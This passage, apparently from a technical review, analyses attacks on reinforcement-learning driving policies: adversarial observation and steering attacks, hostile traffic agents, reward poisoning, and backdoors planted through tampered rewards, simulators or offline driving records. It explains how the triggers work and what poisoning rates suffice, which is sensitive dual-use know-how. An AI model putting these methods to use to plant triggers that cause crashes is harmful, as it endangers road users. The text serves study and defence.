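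The expert consists of five separately trained networks. Each contains three smaller networks and a router that weights them according to the situation. The expert averages the five networks' outputs, and its uncertainty grows when they differ.

A new adversary then learns by PPO with a penalty for departing from the expert's decisions:

objective = usual PPO objective − β × D(adversary, expert)

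D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If β stayed fixed, an imperfect expert would keep pulling the adversary away from the best attack. The researchers therefore reduce β as the adversary's average reward approaches the maximum.

They compared this with three other ways of training the adversary. One used no expert, one subtracted the divergence from the adversary's reward, and one kept the divergence below a set limit. The tests covered the left turn and a merge from a motorway slip road. The adversary could attack at most four times per drive and change each input by up to 0.05. Without attacks, the victims crashed in at most 2% of drives. The collision rates below are averages over five training runs:

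| Victim and task | No expert | Penalty in the reward | Limit on divergence | Shrinking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% | 53.5% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% | 76.2% | 70.3% | 82.5% |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% | 68.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% |

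The shrinking penalty produced the highest collision rate, or tied for it, in five of the six cases. Across all six, it raised the average collision rate from 64% without an expert to 72%. About four fifths of this gain came from the TD3 victim in the left turn, where training without an expert was very unstable, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. With the expert, the deviation fell below 1 point.

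The expert made little difference in the merging task and reduced the collision rate against TD3. Under these limits, the expert alone caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges, far fewer than an adversary trained from scratch. Imitating it was therefore likely to help in left turns but not in merges. The shrinking penalty prevented most, but not all, of the harm from imitating a poor expert.

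These collision rates are lower than those in *Less is More*, but the victims and the limits on the attacks were different. The adversaries also trained for 512,000 steps, compared with 14,000 for each victim.

### Timing attacks on the steering

In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change the steering command instead of the observation. In their CARLA freeway test, a car travelling at 16 m/s had to overtake six vehicles moving at 6 m/s. The attacker tried to push it into one of them from the side.

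The car smooths its steering, so each command is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the new adjustment. If the attacker adds δ to the adjustment, the command becomes

command = 0.9 × previous command + 0.1 × (adjustment + δ)

The largest permitted δ, 1, shifts the command by only 0.1 in a single 0.1-second step. Five such steps in a row shift it by 0.41 if the car does not correct for them. "Few-shot" here therefore means short periods of interference, not the two or three isolated steps that were enough at the SUMO junction.

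Wu and colleagues define critical moments by geometry instead of value. A moment is critical when the car is roughly alongside another vehicle, meaning that the line between them is at least 30 degrees away from that vehicle's direction of travel. The adversary earns a reward for a side collision and, in critical moments, for heading towards the other vehicle. It loses reward for other collisions and for interfering outside critical moments. Its Q-networks estimate the discounted sum of these rewards and penalties, so their output is not a crash probability.

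The adversary either observed traffic through its own camera or used only a motion sensor hidden in the car. With the camera and the largest δ, it reliably caused a collision with the first vehicle and cut the average reward of an image-based driving policy by 84%. The motion-sensor version was less consistent because it had to infer from the car's movements when another vehicle was alongside.

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of driving software. A conventional system with separate planning and control modules coped well with small disturbances but was highly vulnerable to large ones. A policy that drove from images was less precise in normal conditions but withstood large disturbances better. The third system, a policy that received eight numbers describing the planned route and the car's motion, remained stable up to a certain size of disturbance and then failed abruptly. The best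 moment to attack one system may therefore be a poor moment to attack another, even in the same traffic.

Other software in the car can also block an attack when the learned policy is vulnerable. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attempts to use image patches to mislead the steering of agents from a public CARLA leaderboard. Against an agent called TCP, the attacks succeeded only after the researchers switched off its hand-written rules. Rules based on GPS position alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in one simulated town, whatever the learned model predicted.

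## Hostile traffic guided by the car's estimated value

An attacker who controls another vehicle can make a car crash without tampering with its sensors, commands or software. The attacker usually learns how to do this through reinforcement learning while the targeted car's policy stays fixed.

Such an attacker can succeed without being good at the task. In the simulated game *You Shall Not Pass*, one two-legged robot runs towards a finish line while another tries to block it. For *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a blocker that beat the runner by behaving strangely. The runner avoided losing in only 26% of games. When the researchers removed the blocker from the runner's observations, this rose to 98%, so the blocker had won mainly through its effect on what the runner saw. A car can't defend itself by ignoring other vehicles,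 because it has to avoid hitting them.

### When the two rewards do not cancel out

In an earlier attack, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker only to maximise its own reward. In a zero-sum game, where one side's reward is always the negative of the other's, this also minimises the victim's reward. Traffic is not zero-sum, because two drivers both gain when they get through a junction without delay and both lose when they collide.

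Guo and colleagues therefore train the attacker to maximise the difference between the two values:

V_α(s) − V_υ(s)

Here α stands for the attacker and υ for the victim. With made-up values for three ways of driving near the victim, the difference works out as follows:

| Attacker's behaviour | Attacker's value | Victim's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Cuts in and forces the victim to brake | 7 | 3 | 4 |
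| Hits the victim | −2 | −5 | 3 |

An attacker that maximises its own value minus the victim's tends to cut in, because doing so lowers its own value slightly and the victim's a lot. If it maximised only its own value, it would drive normally, and if it minimised only the victim's, it would cause a crash.

This choice depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all of the victim's rewards would not change how it should drive, but the differences would become −8, 1 and 8, and the attacker would choose the crash.

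In a zero-sum game, V_υ equals −V_α, so the difference V_α − V_υ is 2V_α and the best attack is the same as before. Guo and colleagues' method can therefore help only where the two sides' rewards don't sum to zero. Consistent with this, the new attack won 98% of games in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where players also earn rewards along the way, while the earlier attack won 31%. The gains were smaller in four robot games, where the rewards are closer to zero-sum.

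One of those games was a sumo match between four-legged robots. Neither attack won often, but the new attacker learned to get a draw by leaving the arena without touching its opponent, and it won or drew about 88% of matches. This loophole in the rules lowered the victim's value without making the victim play badly. A hostile driver could similarly park across a car's lane, which would stop the car from earning its reward for arriving but would not cause a collision.

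### Estimating the victim's value from outside

The attacker cannot read V_υ from the victim's critic, so it trains a surrogate value network. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, and the victim's expected reward depends only on the current state and the attacker's behavior. The attacker can train the surrogate by temporal-difference learning on its own observations. It needs to know the victim's reward at each step, but not the victim's observations or parameters.

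Unlike the victim's own critic, the surrogate learns from encounters with the attacker, so a good surrogate may estimate the true value in hostile traffic more accurately. It also has to keep learning, because that value changes whenever the attacker's behaviour does.

The attacker uses the surrogate to identify which of its actions hurt the victim. If cutting in moves the victim from a state worth 5 to one worth 3 and the victim receives no reward in between, the victim's advantage at γ = 0.95 is 0.95 × 3 − 5, or −2.15. If the same action has an advantage of −0.4 for the attacker, subtracting the victim's advantage from the attacker's gives 1.75. Because this is positive, training makes cutting in more likely.

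### A reward for unfamiliar situations

An attacker that finds one weakness may keep exploiting it instead of looking for others. Gong, Yang and colleagues (*Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, 2022) kept Guo and colleagues' objective and added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

They measure novelty by random network distillation, which uses two networks that start with random parameters. The target network, g, never changes. The predictor network, ĝ, learns to reproduce the target's output in the situations the attacker visits. The novelty reward is the squared difference between their outputs:

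r_novelty = (ĝ(φ(s)) − g(φ(s)))²

If the target outputs 0.7 in a new situation and the predictor outputs 0.1, the reward is 0.36. After many visits the predictor might output 0.65, and the reward would fall to 0.0025. The attacker then has to find other new situations to earn a large reward.

In the standard method, φ(s) is the raw state. Gong and colleagues instead use the output of the surrogate's last hidden layer, from which the surrogate calculates the victim's value. In a driving scene, moving a parked car far behind the victim would produce a new raw state, but the hidden layer's output might barely change because the parked car has no effect on the victim's future reward. The attacker therefore has less reason to seek irrelevant differences.

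Gong and colleagues describe the novel states as unfamiliar to the victim, but the predictor learns only from games that involve the attacker. A situation that the victim met thousands of times in training therefore still counts as novel when the attacker first reaches it. The hidden layer also changes as the surrogate learns, which can make a familiar situation look new again.

The table shows how often each version of the attacker won, in percent:

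| Game | No novelty reward | Novelty from raw states | Novelty from the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo, four-legged robots | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sumo, two-legged robots | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Gong and colleagues report that the hidden layer improved the average winning rate by 5.8% over raw states. The differences in the table total 29 percentage points, an average of 5.8 points across the five robot games but 4.8 across all six games. Run to Goal accounts for 17 of the 29 points, and the other four robot games gained an average of 3 points.

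The paper calls the version with raw states "victim-unaware", but all three versions subtract the victim's estimated value in their objectives. The experiment therefore tests whether the hidden layer is a better input for the novelty reward, but it cannot show how much the victim's value contributes to the attack as a whole.

### VCAT step by step

Cai and colleagues applied this method to driving as VCAT (vulnerability-aware and curiosity-driven adversarial training). They presented a revised version at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2025. In both versions, one attacking vehicle meets one victim at three simulated junctions. The victim either crosses a junction without signals or turns right or left at a junction with signals.

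The victim first learns to drive in ordinary conditions, and its parameters are then fixed. The attack and the later retraining work as follows:

1. **Guess the victim's reward.** As described earlier, the assumed reward counts arrival, acceleration and collisions. Each has its own weight.
2. **Train the surrogate.** A small network with a hidden layer of 64 units learns the victim's value from the guessed rewards by temporal-difference learning.
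3. **Calculate novelty.** Random network distillation compares its two networks' outputs for the surrogate's hidden layer, as in Gong and colleagues' method.
4. **Update the attacker.** PPO makes an action more likely if it has a high advantage for the attacker, leads to novel situations and has a low advantage for the victim. The novelty advantage has a weight of 0.2. The attacker's own reward only records whether the attack has succeeded.
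5. **Retrain the victim.** Once the attacker stops improving, its parameters stay fixed and the victim learns to maximise its own value minus the attacker's.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat throughout the attacker's training. One line of the published algorithm calculates the novelty advantage from the victim's reward instead of the novelty reward. This is probably a misprint, since the corresponding line in Gong and colleagues' algorithm uses the novelty reward.

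Subtracting the victim's value changes the attacker's goal in a way that is easy to work out. Suppose the attacker earns 1 point for a collision. Let C be the expected discounted number of collisions, which is at most 1 if a collision ends the drive. Let P be the victim's expected discounted reward for reaching the goal, minus its acceleration penalties, and let λ be the weight on collisions in its guessed reward. Then V_α = C and V_υ = P − λC, so

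V_α − V_υ = (1 + λ)C − P

The attacker's objective already includes collisions, so the collision part of the victim's value only increases their weight. If the guessed reward counted only collisions, P would be zero and the best attack would stay the same. Any new incentive comes from P, which rewards the attacker for stopping the car from arriving and for making it brake or accelerate hard.

This incentive can work against collisions. If λ = 1, the reward for arriving is 1 point, and discounting and acceleration are ignored, an attacker that safely blocks the victim for the whole drive scores 0. One that causes a crash 20% of the time and otherwise lets the victim arrive scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.4, on average. Trying to cause a crash scores higher than blocking only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Cai and colleagues do not publish their weights, so the balance in their experiments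 may have been different.

### What the victim's value added

Cai, Cui and colleagues, in *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, the 2025 version, tested the parts of the attack by removing them. The figures are the percentages of runs that ended in a crash, with the reported variation:

| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn | Left turn |
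|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |
| PPO | 21.6 ± 2.9 | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 2.2 ± 0.3 |
| PPO with the victim's value | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| Full method | 83.4 ± 6.4 | 23.8 ± 3.2 | 46.0 ± 4.7 |

Adding the victim's value alone barely changed the crash rate at two of the junctions. In the left turn, it raised the crash rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is large relative to the reported variation, but the attack still failed in more than 96% of runs. Averaged over the three junctions, the crash rate was 10.4% for PPO, 11.0% with the victim's value and 51.1% for the full method.

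Cai and colleagues attribute the weak result to errors in the guessed reward and a lack of exploration. The surrogate learns from the attacker's own drives, so it has few crashes to learn from if the attacker rarely causes one. The formula above suggests that the result could be weak even with an accurate surrogate and the correct reward, because the surrogate's output would partly repeat what the attacker's own critic already estimates, and the rest concerns arrival and comfort.

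The large gain came when the researchers added the novelty reward, but they calculated novelty from the surrogate's hidden layer, so this step introduced both exploration and a second use of victim information. They did not test an attacker that used novelty from raw states and no victim information. The published results are compatible with such an attacker reaching 80% at the first junction, which would make the surrogate almost unnecessary, or 25%, which would make the hidden layer essential.

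Gong and colleagues' games do not answer the question, because all their versions subtract the victim's value. In those games, measuring novelty from raw states raised the average winning rate by only 2.5 points, and using the hidden layer raised it by another 4.8. The much larger increase at the junctions may have a different cause, since the PPO attacker there received so few rewards that it had little to learn from without some form of exploration.

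In the right turn, attackers trained with the algorithms TD3 or DDPG caused slightly more crashes than VCAT, although they had neither a surrogate nor a novelty reward. DDPG did not learn an effective attack at the other two junctions.

### Retraining the victim

The table below combines the different retraining tests in the two versions of the VCAT paper and converts the results to crash rates. The first four rows come from the 2025 version and the last three from the 2024 version. "Flow" is an attacker that creates dangerous scenarios using a normalising flow, a type of generative model.

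| Victim trained against | Tested against | Crossing | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | VCAT | 83.6% | 23.2% | 42.9% |
| Flow | VCAT | 11.8% | 8.0% | 27.1% |
| DDPG | Flow | 82.0% | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| VCAT | Flow | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| DDPG | VCAT | 91.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| VCAT | Random driving | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| VCAT | TD3 | 3.0% | 10.8% | 6.3% |

The best evidence for VCAT comes from comparing the third and fourth rows, where two victims face the same flow attacker. The victim trained against VCAT crashed far less often than the one trained against DDPG, especially at the crossing. Cai and colleagues also compare the second and fourth rows and conclude that VCAT is the stronger attack. Those rows differ in both training and test, so a lower crash rate in the fourth could mean that training against VCAT makes the victim more robust, that the flow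 attacker is weaker, or both.

Neither version tests the VCAT-trained victim against the VCAT attacker, or against a new attacker trained to exploit the retrained victim. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of attacker can greatly change the results. In *StarCraft II*, a victim retrained against the earlier attack avoided losing to it in 87% of games, but avoided losing to Guo and colleagues' attack in only 4%.

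Retraining can also damage ordinary performance. After Gong and colleagues retrained their victims against a fixed attacker, the victims lost to regular opponents more often in four of the six games. In the sumo match between two-legged robots, the share of matches they won or tied fell from 67% to 41%. The VCAT-trained driver shows no comparable decline. Its crash rates against random driving are close to the original victim's 1.0–1.9%.

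### When the attacker does not know the rewards

Building a surrogate requires the victim's rewards, which an attacker on the road cannot observe. Guo and colleagues regard it as reasonable to assume that an attacker can observe them in games, where both players can see who won and often how many units or resources each side has. Another driver can see whether a car crashed or reached the far side of a junction, but not how many points the car's designer deducted for harsh braking.

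Guo and colleagues suggest training the attacker somewhere the rewards are visible and then using it against other victims. They report some success, but the victims in those tests differed only in their training settings and starting conditions. A policy from another manufacturer could differ much more.

VCAT guesses the reward instead. A wrong guess matters less if the attacker only wants a crash, because it doesn't need to reproduce the designer's preferences. It could build the surrogate from collisions alone, which it can observe, but the surrogate would then estimate almost the same thing as the attacker's own critic. If the attacker adds other terms to make the surrogate more informative, it has to guess those terms and their weights.

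Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP), an attack by Zheng, Ma and colleagues, does not use a surrogate. It rewards the attacker for making the victim fail and for exploring, for example by reaching states it has seldom visited. This is close to the version missing from the VCAT experiment. Such an attacker can still find situations the victim handles badly, but it has no estimate of which unfamiliar situations matter to the victim.

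### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A high crash rate may be weak evidence of how well the victim drives. If the attacker drives into a stationary car from behind, even a perfect policy in that car could not prevent the crash. Rewarding the attacker only for collisions does not discourage such crashes, and the VCAT papers do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

The retraining results offer some indirect evidence that better driving could prevent most of the crashes at the crossing. The VCAT attacker crashed into a victim trained in random traffic in 83.6% of runs there, but in only 11.8% when the victim had been trained against the flow attacker. The evidence from the left turn is less clear, because the crash rate fell only from 42.9% to 27.1%, and the remaining crashes could be either unavoidable or further mistakes by the victim.

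FREA, a method by Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), limits the attacker with a feasibility value, which indicates whether the car can still stay safe from its current state. The attacker aims for the boundary of the safe region, where the car can still escape but has little room for error. The feasibility value resembles the reachability values described earlier.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a competing method, criticises FREA for tying this region to a particular driving controller. A state from which the installed controller cannot recover may still be safe for a better one, and such states are the most useful for finding faults. Whether the criticism holds depends on how FREA calculates the region, because a reachability value for the best possible driving would be the same whichever controller was installed.

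*ScenePilot* itself uses two separate numbers at every step. The first, φ, estimates the risk that the car will crash. The second, σ, measures whether a crash is still physically avoidable and is negative when it isn't. The attacker solves

maximise J_φ, subject to J_σ ≥ ε

where J_φ and J_σ are the expected discounted sums of φ and σ. The threshold ε sets how far the scenario must stay from the physical limit.

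Under a constraint on the total, many harmless steps could offset a few in which a crash is unavoidable, so the training program checks each step. If σ is below ε now or at the next step, the update favours actions that raise σ. Otherwise, it favours actions that raise the risk. This rule affects only what the attacker learns, so unavoidable crashes become rare but remain possible.

To calculate σ, *ScenePilot* starts with the distance the car needs to stop if it brakes with no reaction time. It then makes an allowance for how far the car could move sideways before impact. It assumes mild limits. Maximum braking is 3 m/s², so a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres to stop. At 8 m/s², which many cars can manage on a dry road, it would need about 14 metres. Some crashes that the formula treats as unavoidable could therefore be avoidable in a real car.

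The formula can also classify an unavoidable crash as avoidable. It considers only the car and one attacker, so the sideways escape may lead into a wall or a third vehicle. The policies under test may also lack the information to use an escape. In the main experiments, each received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether a vehicle was in front. With these inputs, a car cannot detect a vehicle approaching from the side. Its crash may be physically avoidable, but the designers' choice of inputs is as much at fault as the policy's driving.

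### Can the original risk be recovered?

*ScenePilot* estimates φ with a collision critic. The extra signal in its training is based on F(s) = κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest attacker, and the critic's target is

y = collision + γΦ̂(s′) + γF(s′) − F(s)

The added terms are potential-based shaping. Over an endless drive, they cancel except for −F at the start, so an unrestricted critic would learn Φ̂(s) = Φ(s) − F(s), where Φ is the true discounted risk. Adding F back would recover Φ exactly.

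However, the training program clips every target to the range from 0 to 1, and the critic's output also stays in that range. When the true risk is smaller than F, the correct output would be negative, so the critic cannot produce it.

In the experiments, κ is 1. Suppose a vehicle is 2 metres away in the next lane and the true risk is 0.01. F is 0.5, so the critic should output −0.49. But the lowest it can output is 0, and adding F back gives a risk of 0.5, which is 50 times too high. The recovered risk can never be lower than 1/d, with d in metres, or lower than 1 when the vehicles are less than a metre apart. Most traffic is safe, so the true risk is usually below this floor.

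Clipping also causes errors when the correct output is positive. For example, suppose there is no discounting, F(s) is 0.2, and two next states are equally likely, with risks of 0.1 and 0.7. The true risk is their average, 0.4. The unclipped targets are −0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.2, and adding F back gives the correct 0.4. Clipping changes the first target to 0, which raises the average to 0.25 and the recovered risk to 0.45.

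So the unshaped risk can be recovered exactly only if the correct outputs and all the individual targets stay within the range. The proof also assumes that F fades to zero at the end of the drive. But simulated drives end, and F is especially large when they end in a crash. To remove the error, the program would have to set F to 0 whenever a drive ends.

A separate choice distorts the estimates further. Training gives targets above 0.85 a weight of 50, so that the critic does not ignore rare collisions. If 2% of the targets for a state are 1 and the rest are 0, the output that minimises the weighted error is

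50 × 0.02 / (50 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 0.51

The critic would thus report a 2% risk as about 51%, even without shaping or clipping.

The recovered φ is therefore a mixture of risk and closeness. It can still guide an attacker, because getting close is often a step towards a crash, and the collision rates below do not depend on whether φ is accurate. But *ScenePilot* also measures how varied its scenarios are by counting the combinations of φ and σ they cover, so part of the measured variety may be differences in distance.

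### What the avoidable scenarios achieved

The main tests used SafeBench, a collection of eight traffic situations in the CARLA simulator, with ten routes for each. *ScenePilot* trained an attacker on every route against one victim and kept the ten most dangerous drives. It then tested three learned policies on these drives, and 89.3% of runs ended in a collision. The best competing method, ChatScene, reached 83.1%.

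The 89.3% figure covers a selection of the worst drives. Crashes were much less common during training, and they became rarer the further the attacker had to stay from the physical limit. In one set of scenarios, the crash rate was 37.6% with ε between 0 and 0.1, 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35.

Better-equipped drivers were also harder to crash into. In a separate test of 100 left turns across oncoming traffic, the attacker trained against CARLA's built-in autopilot. The table compares it with an older generator called KING:

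| Driving system | Crashes with KING | Crashes with *ScenePilot* |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, which receives exact traffic positions | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser, which uses raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent, which follows written rules | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 policy | 20% | 57% |
| SAC policy | 60% | 79% |
| PPO policy | 96% | 88% |

The average rose from 38% to 49%, but the first three systems avoided at least 84% of the crashes. The high rates in the main tests are therefore due in large part to the weak policies that SafeBench provides.

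An ablation on two situations compared the full method with versions that kept only one of its two signals. For running a red light, the crash rate was 37% with the risk estimate alone, 75% with the physical limit alone and 93% with both. For right turns, the rates were 12%, 74% and 91%. In the version with risk alone, φ limited how dangerous the scenario could become, while a separate reward based on time-to-collision guided the attack, so the low crash rates do not show that a risk estimate is a poor guide for an attacker.

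Training on *ScenePilot*'s scenarios made one of the policies much safer in similar situations. Its crash rate on routes held out for testing fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. However, the ChatScene-trained policy did better in the two situations with obstacles, crashing in 5% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 20% and 17.5% for the *ScenePilot*-trained policy.

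Some of the improvement could come from driving less. The researchers note that a policy can learn to stop if this training goes on too long, so they reported the version with the lowest crash rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They chose that threshold because, they say, most attacks happen after that point. It would still allow a policy that drives a third of the route and then stops.

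## Corrupting the value estimate itself

The attacks described so far target a car that has already been trained. An attacker who can alter the training data can make the critic output false values even when the car's observations of the road are correct.

The simplest way to do this is to change the reward. The critic's training target is r + γV̂(s′), so replacing the reward r with a false one, r̃, shifts the target by r̃ − r. The resulting estimate is part of the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards. For a fixed policy and an otherwise accurate critic, the error eventually settles at

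V̂(s) − V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (r̃ₜ − rₜ) ]

The correct rewards cancel, which leaves the discounted sum of the attacker's changes.

### Three states before a collision

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry through three states: far, near and very near. In each state it can stop, which ends the drive with a reward of 0, or carry on. Carrying on earns 1 point in the first two states and causes a collision in the third, with a penalty of 20. Early in training the policy chooses each option half the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

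Carrying on from the very near state is worth −20 and stopping is worth 0, so the state's value is −10. Carrying on from the near state is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, which gives that state a value of −4. The table compares these values with those the critic learns if the attacker changes the collision penalty to 0:

| State | Carrying on, correct penalty | State value, correct penalty | Carrying on, no penalty | State value, no penalty |
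|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | −2.6 | −1.3 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| Near | −8 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very near | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The missing penalty changes the policy through the advantage. In the near state, carrying on has an advantage of −8 − (−4) = −4 with the correct penalty, so training makes it rarer. Without the penalty, its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training makes it more common. The same reversal happens in the far state. In the very near state, both options look equally good without the penalty, so training does not teach the car to stop.

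Eventually the policy always continues from the first two states but still chooses at random in the third. The critic then values the far state at 1.9, although its true value is −6.2.

With the original half-and-half policy, the attacker would have to remove the penalty from about 64% of collisions to reverse the advantage in the far state and about 89% in the near state. Those collisions may still be a tiny part of the data. If drives last 300 steps and one in 1,000 ends in a crash, removing the penalty from 90% of the crashes changes about three records in a million. However, a developer who compared the recorded collisions with the recorded penalties would notice the change.

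### Reward poisoning

Falsifying rewards in this way is called reward poisoning. While the policy is still learning, it produces its own data as it drives, so an attacker has to choose which rewards to change before the later data exist. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) proposed an attack on policy-gradient methods that works under this restriction and needs no prior knowledge of the environment.

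An attacker can also use the learner's value estimate to decide when to act. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the estimated Q-value exceeds a threshold. The learner then treats some of its best actions as harmful.

In simulated lane-following experiments by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir, tampering with the rewards of a PPO policy made the car drive the wrong way along the road. Duckietown, an educational robotics platform, describes the experiments but gives no collision rates.

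According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the effects of reward poisoning grow exponentially with the number of training episodes. However, if the attacker changes each reward by at most Δ, the formula above limits the error in a fixed policy's value estimate to Δ/(1 − γ), or 20Δ at γ = 0.95.

### Backdoors

A backdoored policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so it can pass testing that would probably catch a policy that drives badly everywhere.

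Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in policies for six Atari games. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a corner of the image. When the patch was present during training, the attacker set the reward to +1 if the policy took a target action and −1 otherwise.

The attack depends on penalizing other actions. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, then, ignoring later rewards, the critic's value for those images would also rise to about 1 and no action would have an advantage. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker forces the target action in half of the altered images and other actions in the rest, so the average reward is 0 and the target action has an advantage of +1. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough.

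*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to automated cars that smooth traffic on simulated one-lane and two-lane circuits. Certain traffic conditions triggered the backdoor, which made the car either accelerate into the vehicle in front or set off a traffic jam. Normal driving may give little sign of such a backdoor. In *SleeperNets* (2024), poisoned policies for a simulated highway merge kept 98.6% to 99.7% of the normal return when the trigger was absent.

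More recent attacks do not need false rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, hide a backdoor attack called Daze in the simulator where the policy trains:

1. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and returns the normal state, so the policy can choose again at no cost.
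3. If the policy responds differently, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones.

Random actions usually earn less than the target action, so the policy learns to take the target action. The rewards correctly reflect what happens in the simulator, so someone inspecting them would not find a forged entry. The critic's estimates can also be accurate in the simulator, but they are wrong on the road, where ignoring the trigger does no harm and obeying it may cause a crash.

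Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on a small wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. In simulation, the trigger made the robot accelerate, which was the target action, in 92% of cases. The average return without the trigger was 227, compared with 238 for an unpoisoned policy. A SleeperNets attack adapted to this task succeeded in 99.8% of cases, but the average return without the trigger fell to 159. The standard deviation of that return was 138, so some training runs may have failed while others went well.

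The researchers also transferred a Daze-poisoned policy to a physical robot, which accelerated, hardly turned and crashed when the trigger appeared. The success rates all come from simulation, so they do not measure how often this would happen on the real robot.

A backdoor can also leave the value estimate intact. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that edits the parameters of a finished policy without any training data. If the attacker edits only the actor, a separate critic remains unchanged.

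The trigger can even be in ordinary code. In *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, He, Zhao and Mori tested inserted code on a simulated racing car with five possible steering angles. When the trigger conditions held, the code changed the steering to a neighbouring angle. This attack succeeded in about 60% of 50 runs with one trigger and 78% with another. Changing the sensor readings instead had almost no effect, which the researchers attribute to the coarse steering.

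### Poisoned driving records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Developers may download these records or send them to another company for labelling, which gives an attacker a chance to change them. The policy does no further driving during training, so new experience cannot expose a false reward.

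Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, poisoned 10% of the training data for cars in the MetaDrive simulator. The trigger was a pattern of movement by two other vehicles, so the attacker could activate it without access to the car's sensors. In the poisoned records, the attacker replaced the car's action with a sudden left turn and falsified the reward.

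The table gives the share of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination. Each figure comes from 100 drives, and the two figures in a cell are for two harder maps. The paper's labels for these maps are inconsistent, so the table does not distinguish them.

| Trigger | Easy map, with trigger | Harder maps, no trigger | Harder maps, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles pass the car at the same time | 100% | 15%, 33% | 100%, 100% |
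| One vehicle passes and another overtakes | 100% | 21%, 29% | 89%, 100% |
| One vehicle brakes and another overtakes | 90% | 21%, 34% | 56%, 73% |

Without poisoning, the car always arrived on the easy map and failed in 18% and 23% of drives on the two harder maps. With the poisoned policies, it still always arrived on the easy map when the trigger was absent.

These failures include stops as well as collisions. In another version the target action was sudden braking, and a car that stops also fails to arrive. The false left turn could cause crashes, and Chen and colleagues describe cars hitting the roadside.

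A policy trained only on the trigger also reacted to similar harmless traffic, such as one vehicle passing instead of two, and failed in 78% to 100% of these cases. Adding examples of similar traffic with the correct action reduced the failure rate to at most 13%, which makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

An earlier attack, *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), used an image patch instead of traffic. The researchers first trained a policy to minimise the return. They then added a small white square to some of the recorded images, replaced the recorded actions with that policy's choices and assigned those actions a high reward. They altered 10% of the data and tested nine training methods on a lane-driving task in CARLA and three robot tasks.

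In the driving task, showing the square for 20 consecutive steps reduced the return by an average of 47.4%. Five of the nine policies already drove poorly before the square appeared, with returns of 49 or less, compared with 440 for the best clean policy. For the other four, the average reduction was about a third. The return does not measure how many crashes the backdoor caused.

### Does the false reward do the damage?

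These attacks change the recorded actions as well as the rewards, so a successful backdoor does not prove that a false value estimate caused the bad driving. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so a false reward cannot explain why the cloned policy in Gong and colleagues' driving task lost 35.5% of its return when the trigger appeared. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, also planted backdoors in cloned policies through their training data.

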